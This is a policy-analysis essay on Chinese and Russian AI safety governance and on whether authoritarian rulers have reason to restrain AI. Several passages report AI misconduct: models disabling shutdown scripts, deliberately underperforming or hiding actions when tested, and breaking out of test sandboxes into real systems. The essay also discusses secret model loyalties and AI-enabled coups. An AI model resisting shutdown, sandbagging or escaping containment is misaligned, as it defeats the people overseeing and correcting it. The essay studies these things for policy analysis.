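### What the leaders have said

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, publishes the newsletter.

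That April the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Outsiders see only official summaries of these meetings. In Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi mostly talks about gaining the lead in AI and improving Chinese chips and software, but he also calls for new laws and for monitoring of risks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that he called the risks "unprecedented" and wanted systems for early warning and emergency response. Earlier policy statements had been much vaguer.

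Xi went further in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In DigiChina's *Forum* of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised loss of control in January, but in a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

Arcesati doubts that Xi meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by "control". In Chinese policy, the word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or the use of domestic technology. But Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that one leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me".

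Speeches like these don't legally bind companies, but they do shape what officials write. Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response appeared almost word for word in the September 2026 version of the governance framework, though still as something for China to build.

### Three versions of a framework

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that also wrote the chatbot test, has published the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration guides the work, and research institutes and companies help.

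In version 1.0, the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this principle concerned threats to human survival.

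Version 2.0 also covered misuse, warning of a loss of control over the "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The Carnegie Endowment quotes this passage as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risk than in the first version. The document's other concerns include unemployment, emotional dependence on chatbots and students who stop thinking for themselves.

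TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen on a small scale. It cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their tasks.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Models broke out of isolated test environments and intruded on real systems outside, to improve their scores.

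The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust. It also says AI is starting to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether this might become too fast for people to foresee and control. These concerns are close to the main worries of Western safety researchers, which weakens the view that Chinese officials mean only censorship when they talk about AI safety.

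But TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority". Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips, so the document's length doesn't show how much of TC260's concern is about catastrophe.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the regulator is using the annual updates to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules. Technical standards like the chatbot test could still give the framework some force. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, which may speed up the writing of national standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

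Guidelines issued in May 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, came closer to instructions. The Straits Times reports that China's Cyberspace Administration and other bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final decision. A requirement to improve is hard to enforce without a test that a developer can fail.

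### The law

China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under the article, the state is to support research and computing power and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* takes this as a sign of continuing official attention, but the article creates no binding duties for developers. It mainly gives regulators a legal basis for rules they might write later.

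China has been discussing a general AI law for years. In 2025 policymakers seemed to prefer small, targeted rules, with a full law as a distant goal, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Models that stay inside a company are still exempt from the filing rules.

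The EU is much stricter. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale or fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no comparable federal law. A June 2026 executive order began to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the tests as voluntary and incomplete. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

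### An association and some promises

Several governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced models. Leading Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

Its members include influential people. The Carnegie Endowment names Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. The group's formal relationship with the government is unclear. It gives foreigners someone to talk to about AI safety, but it isn't a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

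Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, first through a state research institute in December 2024 and again under the association in July 2025. The second version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that made international pledges at an earlier summit in Seoul, in 2024, had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven among companies elsewhere.

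### Who tests Chinese models?

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published the most detailed early tests in July 2025. It tested Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as hacking, deception, self-replication and helping to make biological or chemical weapons, then sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red, but for biological and chemical weapons the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in yellow, the zone for models that need added safeguards before release.

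More recent results are worse. Concordia AI runs a platform that scores frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, though developers have no obligation to respond to the scores. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

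Official bodies have begun testing too. A state-backed institute extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in 2026. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority, and that it found most of the coding models it examined had weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Foreign testers can examine Chinese models as well, because many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In August 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the institute's isolated test environment.

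Publishing the weights also removes most of the developer's control. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer can't repair every copy. Whether to publish is therefore the most important safety decision a Chinese company makes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back that model's weights for a time because of its hacking ability. A delay can help if defenders use the time to repair software, since the model's skill at finding flaws is as useful to them as to attackers. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

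The delay was unusual for the industry. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories kept training open models for cyber tasks while some American ones slowed their releases. It also mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government by hackers using open-source AI agents.

Graylin and colleagues offer an explanation from the Shanghai conference, where Chinese developers generally treated safety as complying with government rules, which they already found burdensome. People close to the regulators said that "safety" meant security and control of information. If developers do only what the rules require, and the rules don't require tests for weapons or loss of control, few will run thorough ones. Some developers said US chip restrictions left them too little computing power for safety testing. They had an obvious interest in saying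 so, but a laboratory short of chips may well cut testing before training.

To require such tests, a regulator would need both technical skill and the authority to block a release. The Asia Society finds that in both China and the United States, the skill and the authority tend to belong to different agencies.

### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

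Some items are clearly about dangerous capabilities. The draft bans the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse that could threaten critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

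The draft also restricts the core technology of any large model that is trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. California's law uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models, but it imposes safety duties on their developers, whereas China's draft would require a licence to export the technology.

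Technology that is already public is exempt. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, applies the rules to existing models:

| Model | Meets a condition? | Weights published? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes, over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes, 1.6 trillion parameters but in the top ten | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Yes, over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

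This makes little sense as protection against misuse. The draft restricts ERNIE 5.0, whose weights were already unavailable to criminals abroad, but not Kimi K3, which they can download. Foreigners may also keep using restricted models through apps and websites. The draft mainly affects companies that sell or license their technology abroad or install unpublished models there.

The exemption makes more sense if the draft's main purpose is to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. 荣 traces the controls largely to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's government blocked the sale in April 2026. The ban on exporting malware generators doesn't fit this explanation, so the draft probably serves both purposes.

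It also does not restrict models that stay in China, so a laboratory there could train a system far above the 10²⁶ threshold without a licence.

China may yet restrict the publication of AI models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that the government may introduce stricter rules for riskier open models. But Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in his speech that month, and open-source AI has won Chinese companies many users in developing countries.

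### Agreements with the United States

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the most specific thing the two countries have agreed about AI. This would rule out something like the fully automatic retaliation that Belyakov wanted the Soviet Union to develop. But neither side can inspect the other's command system, and a leader gives up little by making the promise, because he keeps control of the decision himself.

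Xi and President Donald Trump also agreed in September 2026 that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. When the head of the American company Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown that month, China's Foreign Ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and Trump also opposed limits.

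The incident channel could be useful even if the two sides distrust each other. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But no published rule yet obliges either country to use the channel, whereas the treaty that the Soviet Union signed after Chernobyl obliges countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

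The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but not which systems that covered or how either country could check that the other was doing so.

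### Russia

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia's government is more personalist than China's, since no party can check Putin. Its official documents on AI up to 2024 are mostly about catching up.

Putin approved a national AI strategy by decree in 2019 and revised it in 2024. One of its principles forbids using AI to harm people deliberately and calls for preventing or minimising the technology's risks. The strategy guides government programmes but sets no tests for developers.

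A 2020 Russian law created binding rules, but its main purpose was to let the government suspend existing regulations so that companies can test new technology, such as driverless vehicles. A 2024 amendment requires trial participants who use AI to insure themselves against harming people, and requires a commission to investigate when harm occurs. These rules cover accidents in approved trials, not the capabilities of AI models in general.

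Large Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, signed an AI ethics code in 2021 that addresses loss of control. They promised to cooperate in preventing threats from "strong" AI, and the code calls for state control of its use. The code is voluntary. It also proposes no limits on the state, so even as written it would constrain only the ruler's subordinates.

Russia has resisted international limits on AI. In December 2024 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported and only Belarus and North Korea also opposed. It has been more willing to work with China. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to form a working group on AI that would cover ethics and governance as well as industry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

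None of these documents is more recent than 2024, so they don't show what Russia requires of its developers today. They are also a poor test of whether personalist rulers are more careless with AI, because Russian companies have not built frontier models, so Putin has had less reason than Xi to regulate them. Xiaomeng Lu argues in DigiChina's forum that China also treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while its own models lagged behind.

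### Is China courting a disaster?

In May 2023, two months before the Interim Measures, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China was heading for an AI accident. Their essay, "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe", begins with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from neglected safety measures at a power station, "exacerbated by authoritarian crisis bungling", rather than from the nuclear war between the superpowers that people feared. Drexel and Kelley thought China's haste to catch up in AI could lead to a similar disaster, as its haste had before.

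A year later the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. She argued that China's AI laws did little to protect the public and mainly signalled support for the industry. She thought this leniency might help Chinese companies in the short term, but that rules that lag behind the technology could lead to accidents "and even disasters". Any government that wants its companies to win could make the same choice, so her argument doesn't depend on authoritarian rule.

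Carnegie's China specialists and Concordia AI have since documented a real change in official Chinese thinking, citing three frameworks, each more specific than the last, a new working group on standards, and Xi's speeches. China also has a standard on responding to AI emergencies, which is directly relevant to the charge of mishandling crises, though no serious emergency is known to have tested it.

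The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because officials can worry about a danger without restricting it. The evidence on restrictions so far supports Drexel and Kelley. More than three years after their essay, China still has no published rule that would stop a company from training a model that could help design a pathogen, and Lu describes China's requirements for advanced models as modest. Drexel and Kelley's explanation is less convincing than their forecast, because the US federal government has not passed such a rule either.

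China's position partly resembles that of the Soviet nuclear industry in 1984, in that experts have described the faults in writing but the organisations that could fix them are not required to. However, Soviet engineers described the faults in private letters, whereas TC260 publishes its warnings in Chinese and English. Foreign laboratories can also download most leading Chinese models and look for faults themselves, as long as Chinese companies continue to publish their weights. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, notes that the rising cost of training makes it more tempting for them to stop.

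## Does the wish to stay in power make rulers careful with AI?

At the end of May 2023, Elon Musk visited China and warned senior leaders that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could take power from the Communist Party. According to Butts, in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, Musk thought the warning "resonated" because no government wants a machine to unseat it. In Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark retells the story to argue that China has little incentive to build such an AI.

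The story is weak evidence about Chinese policy. Musk is the source for how the officials reacted, and the government had published its draft chatbot rules in April, before he arrived. But Musk's argument doesn't depend on their reaction. An AI that escapes control directly threatens the regime's survival, so a ruler should want to prevent that even if he doesn't care about anyone else's safety.

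### AI as a rival

The historian Yuval Noah Harari notes that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from revolutions, which agrees with Svolik's count of fallen dictators. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an autocrat who gives AI systems too much power might become their puppet. He thinks AI could gain this kind of control more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a centralised dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

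AI could endanger a ruler without rebelling against him. If he relies on an AI system to tell him which generals are plotting, an error or tampering could lead him to purge the officers who would have protected him. Harari has said elsewhere that the only thing missing is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. It is hard to predict whether they will. A suspicious ruler may distrust software as much as his ministers, or he may prefer it because it has no ties to a faction or an ambitious family.

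To keep control of their nuclear weapons, Soviet leaders put coded locks on missiles and Chinese leaders kept warheads in a mountain, although both measures could have hindered retaliation. A ruler who accepts that risk to stop a mutinous general might accept a similar one to keep an AI system under control.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A dictator controls his officers with threats and rewards, but he can't imprison an AI system, frighten it into a confession or inspire it to love the regime. AI may also put many citizens out of work and leave them resentful.

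The comparison with officers is incomplete, because engineers can retrain or delete an AI system, which is more control than any ruler has over a general's mind. That control only helps if they notice the problem and the system doesn't stop them from fixing it. China's safety framework cites models that hid what they had done or disabled a shutdown script. The case for caution therefore depends mostly on how well engineers can detect and correct bad behaviour, and much less on the fact that rulers have nothing to threaten an AI with.

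### Soldiers who cannot refuse

On the night of 20 August 1991, commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading resistance to the coup. The coup collapsed the next day. With reliable fighting robots, the plotters would not have needed Alpha's consent.

The main reason to doubt that staying in power requires caution with AI is that AI could make rulers less dependent on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their policies, and either group may refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace both with systems loyal to one person. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says the need for human enforcers limits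 how repressive today's autocracies can be.

As early as 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* observed that a ruler need not worry that an autonomous weapon will withdraw its support or demand more pay. Harari says Romania's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height, all of whom Nicolae Ceaușescu had to keep loyal. They did not save him when the army changed sides in December 1989. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) treats such a refusal to defend the ruler as a form of disloyalty distinct from a coup. Machines that always obeyed a ruler would protect him against both.

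No government has such machines yet. In its April 2025 report, Forethought assumes AI far more capable than anything then available. Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that autocrats still need people to act on what surveillance reveals, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. But a ruler who expects loyal machines within a decade has a reason to hurry now, and to resist any rule that would keep humans in the chain of command.

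A ruler also has reason to fear the engineers. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty to himself while it appeared to serve the state. That system could then build the same loyalty into its successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy one that passed all their tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyberattack might let the attacker take command of an automated army rather than just disable it. If the army's tanks share software, a single flaw could lose the ruler all of them, whereas a defecting crew takes only one tank.

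Foreign enemies normally give officers some reason to stay loyal. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a stronger foreign threat makes officers less likely to attempt a coup, because they must expect to defeat the enemy themselves after taking power. This deterrent would not apply to a hacker working for the enemy, or presumably to an AI system with aims of its own.

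Fear of secret loyalties in AI systems could lead a ruler to pay for useful safety research. Auditors looking for them would examine the model, its training data and its training code, and might discover other hidden aims. But the ruler mainly needs to know that a system obeys him, and an AI that obeys him could still help a careless laboratory make a pathogen.

A ruler might even want an AI that nobody can correct. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could solve the problem of succession by directing an AI to pursue his goals after his death and using technical measures to keep those goals from changing. This would appeal most to a personalist ruler, whose regime often collapses without him. He would be deliberately building loss of control into the system, since his successors could not change its goals. 80,000 Hours considers lasting totalitarian rule unlikely,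 with a very rough estimate of under 1 percent over the next century.

### What the ruler hears about the danger

Harari has also argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, once a weakness of dictatorships, into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagree in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They argue that officials in authoritarian systems falsify data that affect their careers, and that a machine that learns from false data gives false answers (summarised in Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). Authoritarian governments also have fewer open critics who could point out the errors.

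The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media service, with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. According to the abstract quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI censored, and accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began saying what they really thought. More data of the same kind hardly helped. Farrell reports that adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy, so China's censors could benefit from free speech abroad.

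Yang studied censorship, and nobody has done the same experiment with safety reports, but the same mechanism should apply. An AI trained on falsified safety reports will repeat their errors, and the ruler may believe the AI because it looks impartial.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials suppress alerts from AI systems when leaders want stability and inflate them when leaders want vigilance, while companies selling the technology overstate its reliability. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

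Even an honest system can overwhelm its users with false alarms. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, or about a thousand for each real threat. A monitor that watches AI agents for rare attempts to escape could have the same problem, and its operators might start ignoring it.

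AI could still improve a ruler's information in some cases. Molly Roberts, a political scientist whom Truex interviewed, thinks automated surveillance may reduce a government's dependence on people whose interests differ from its own. A sensor that sends data directly to the capital bypasses officials who might distort reports to protect their careers, although somebody has to install it honestly and understand what it measures.

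Collective rule doesn't necessarily prevent serious mistakes. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression makes him safer for now but would leave him worse off if he later lost power. He therefore values loyalty more and competence less, which makes serious mistakes more likely. The paper finds that this can happen even in highly institutionalised regimes.

### The ruler's calculation

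All these motives fit into a simple inequality. A ruler who cares only about his own interests accepts a safety constraint if

*Δp* × *L* > *K* + *S* + *D*

- *Δp* is how much he believes the constraint will reduce the probability of an accident.
- *L* is what an accident would cost him.
- *K* is the control he gives up. It is negative if the constraint increases his control over other people.
- *S* is the strategic advantage he loses to rivals.
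- *D* is the damage from disclosing faults or secrets.

Suppose a constraint would cut the probability of an accident by two percentage points (*Δp* = 0.02), and the ruler would lose 100 in an accident. The left side is then 2. Let *S* be 1 and *D* be 0.5. A constraint on companies and officers might strengthen the ruler slightly (*K* = −0.5), while a constraint on the ruler himself would weaken him (*K* = 1.5).

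| Whom it binds | *Δp* he believes | Benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinates | 0.02 | 2 | −0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 1 | Accepts |
| The ruler | 0.02 | 2 | 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 | Refuses |
| Subordinates | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 | Refuses |
| The ruler | 0.005 | 0.5 | 3 | Refuses |

The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but they show how bad information can change a ruler's decision. In the last two rows, the ruler's aides have understated the danger, so he thinks the constraint would help only a quarter as much. He then rejects a rule for his subordinates that would have served his interests. Aides can also exaggerate what a safeguard achieves, and he might then accept a useless one.

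*L* is the ruler's own loss, which may be much smaller than everyone else's. If the world's loss from an accident were 1,000, the benefit to the world would be 20, far more than the cost of 3 that makes him refuse. He might give little weight to a pathogen that killed mainly foreigners, but he would give a great deal to an AI that could overthrow him. Elected leaders may also undervalue foreign lives, but they have less to fear from losing office.

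*K* should include the appeal of machines that cannot refuse a ruler's orders. A rule against weapons that can fire without human approval would deny him such machines, so it would constrain him as well as the army. If he badly wants them, *K* could be large enough to outweigh even a serious risk of accidents.

Competition can prevent constraints on subordinates as well. In the example, the ruler refuses them once *S* exceeds 2. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's view that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese leaders can make the same argument about America. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, says the imminent development of superintelligence threatens the power of everyone not developing it. A ruler who believes this will see falling behind as another danger to his regime, and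 may consider a risky AI programme safer than a cautious one.

The inequality leaves out timing. A coup could happen this year, while the worst AI accident might be ten years away. A ruler who isn't sure of surviving until then will give the accident less weight.

### Personalist rulers and ruling parties

Personalist rule changes several of these quantities. Losing office is more dangerous for a personalist ruler, so *K* is higher for any constraint that gives someone else a veto. Frightened aides may understate the danger, which lowers the *Δp* he believes. But *L* is also high, because he could lose everything if an AI escaped control. A personalist ruler who receives accurate warnings might therefore be very careful about loss of control, and we can't tell from the inequality alone which effect is larger.

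Under single-party rule, the leader's colleagues may accept a rule that he would refuse. Suppose a proposed rule would require three members of a ruling committee to approve any order to an automated army. For the leader *K* is 1.5, so he refuses. His colleagues see the rule as a constraint on someone else, so their *K* might be −0.5, and they would accept it. If they can outvote him, the rule passes. The Soviet Union's apparent division of launch authority fits this pattern. But an independent regulator that could overrule the whole committee would take some power from every member, so they might all oppose it.

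| Constraint | Personalist ruler | Ruling party |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Accepts | Accepts |
| Power to shut AI systems down | Accepts if he controls it | Accepts, and may share it among leaders |
| Independent testing | Accepts testers who report only to him | Accepts testers who report to the party |
| Pause in development | Refuses unless rivals pause too | Refuses unless rivals pause too |
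| Foreign inspection | Usually refuses, but may accept suddenly and later reverse himself | Usually refuses, and is slower to change course |

A ruler loses little by requiring content filters, because they limit companies and can also suppress criticism. He also loses little by filtering instructions for making weapons, so he should be willing to do it. China's chatbot test doesn't require any questions about weapons, which fits the inequality poorly unless officials thought such questions would hardly reduce the danger. China's political filters and its power to suspend services fit better, but they aren't an independent test of the idea, because the idea came partly from the Chinese and Soviet cases.

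The power to shut down AI systems protects a ruler from AI that does not follow his orders, but in a crisis an enemy or a plotter could use it to disable his police and army, much as the 1991 plotters cut Gorbachev off from his nuclear forces. A personalist ruler will probably want sole control of the switch, but that control is of little use if he gives the dangerous orders himself or if the AI has already deceived him.

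Good testers would also give a ruler a more accurate *Δp*, so he might set up two rival teams and forbid them to talk to each other. He has much less reason to let them publish their findings or stop a project he wants. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* uses cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy to question a proposed treaty that depends on AI regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". A regulator without that independence could still find faults, but the leadership would decide whether anyone fixed them.

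A pause is attractive only if rivals accept one too. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. In the worked example, a mutual pause might reduce *S* from 1 to 0, and its inspectors might raise *D* from 0.5 to 1. If the agreement limited only companies, the total would be −0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5, and the ruler would accept. If it also limited his own military projects, the total would be 1.5 + 0 + 1 = 2.5, and he would still refuse.

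Regime type may affect how long a foreign inspection agreement lasts more than whether a government signs one, since a ruler who can admit inspectors without anyone else's approval, as Gaddafi did, can also expel them. 80,000 Hours warns that a totalitarian government could take control of an international body with enough power to monitor and enforce limits on AI. So countries that don't trust each other might agree to inspectors who can look and report but can't give orders.

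### How far the nuclear comparison goes

ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* suggests that AI could follow a similar path to nuclear weapons once the main rivals are evenly matched. Fear of nuclear war led the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate treaties and accept international oversight. But AI is harder to control centrally than warheads are.

In China, as in the United States, companies build the leading AI models. Their engineers usually understand the models better than regulators do, and the companies need products to sell. A ruler can give companies orders more easily than he can accept limits on himself, but he also depends on them for economic growth and an advantage over foreign rivals.

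An AI model is a computer file, so someone who copies it can make as many more copies as he likes, and the original owner may not notice. A stolen warhead is much harder to duplicate because it contains scarce material. Copying also spreads mistakes. Soviet designers could reserve their strictest safeguards for the top of the chain of command, but if an army used the same faulty model at every level, every copy would have the same fault.

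Governments hope never to fire their nuclear weapons, so a lock on a warhead interferes with very little in peacetime. But people use AI every day to write software, answer customers and do research. Any safeguard that slows it down or makes it refuse requests gets in the way of this work, so someone will always be asking to relax it. Everyday use also helps safety by revealing faults before they become catastrophic. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Axios. Small failures like this could convince a ruler that the danger is real, if his aides tell him about them.

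It is also hard to store AI apart from the means of using it. China could keep a warhead in Shaanxi and its missile in another province. A government could likewise keep an AI model's file away from the computers that run it, but then nobody could use the model. Once the model is running, the same computers make it both useful and dangerous. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent with the right access may also be able to change the software that restrains it.

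Advanced AI may also differ from nuclear weapons in how many people can obtain it. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether it will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the ability to cause destruction. If only a few states have dangerous systems, each can guard its own much as it guards its warheads, but if small groups can obtain them too, a ruler who locks up his own models is still exposed to everyone else's.

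The best reply is that AI depends on things governments can find and control. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, kept in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. A government could license the chips, record where they are, and cut the power to a data centre in an emergency. The number of developers may also fall. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and thinks rising costs or government centralisation could leave very few frontier projects. A ruler could supervise two or three data centres much more closely than hundreds of companies.

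Because training a model takes so much computing power, AI at that stage is more like nuclear weapons than the ease of copying suggests. The comparison is weaker after training. Governments can use chip controls to limit how many copies people run at once, but not to recall a model that a company has already published, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Inspectors would also have trouble telling what a data centre was doing. Satellites can count data centres, as they once counted missile silos, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model to design weapons or to help people shop.

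Centralisation also creates a political danger for the ruler. Forethought thinks the risk of an AI-enabled coup is much higher if one project is far ahead of the others, so it recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator might accept the first recommendation, since dictators have often kept rival security forces to watch one another. The inequality implies he would refuse the second, because it would bind him too.
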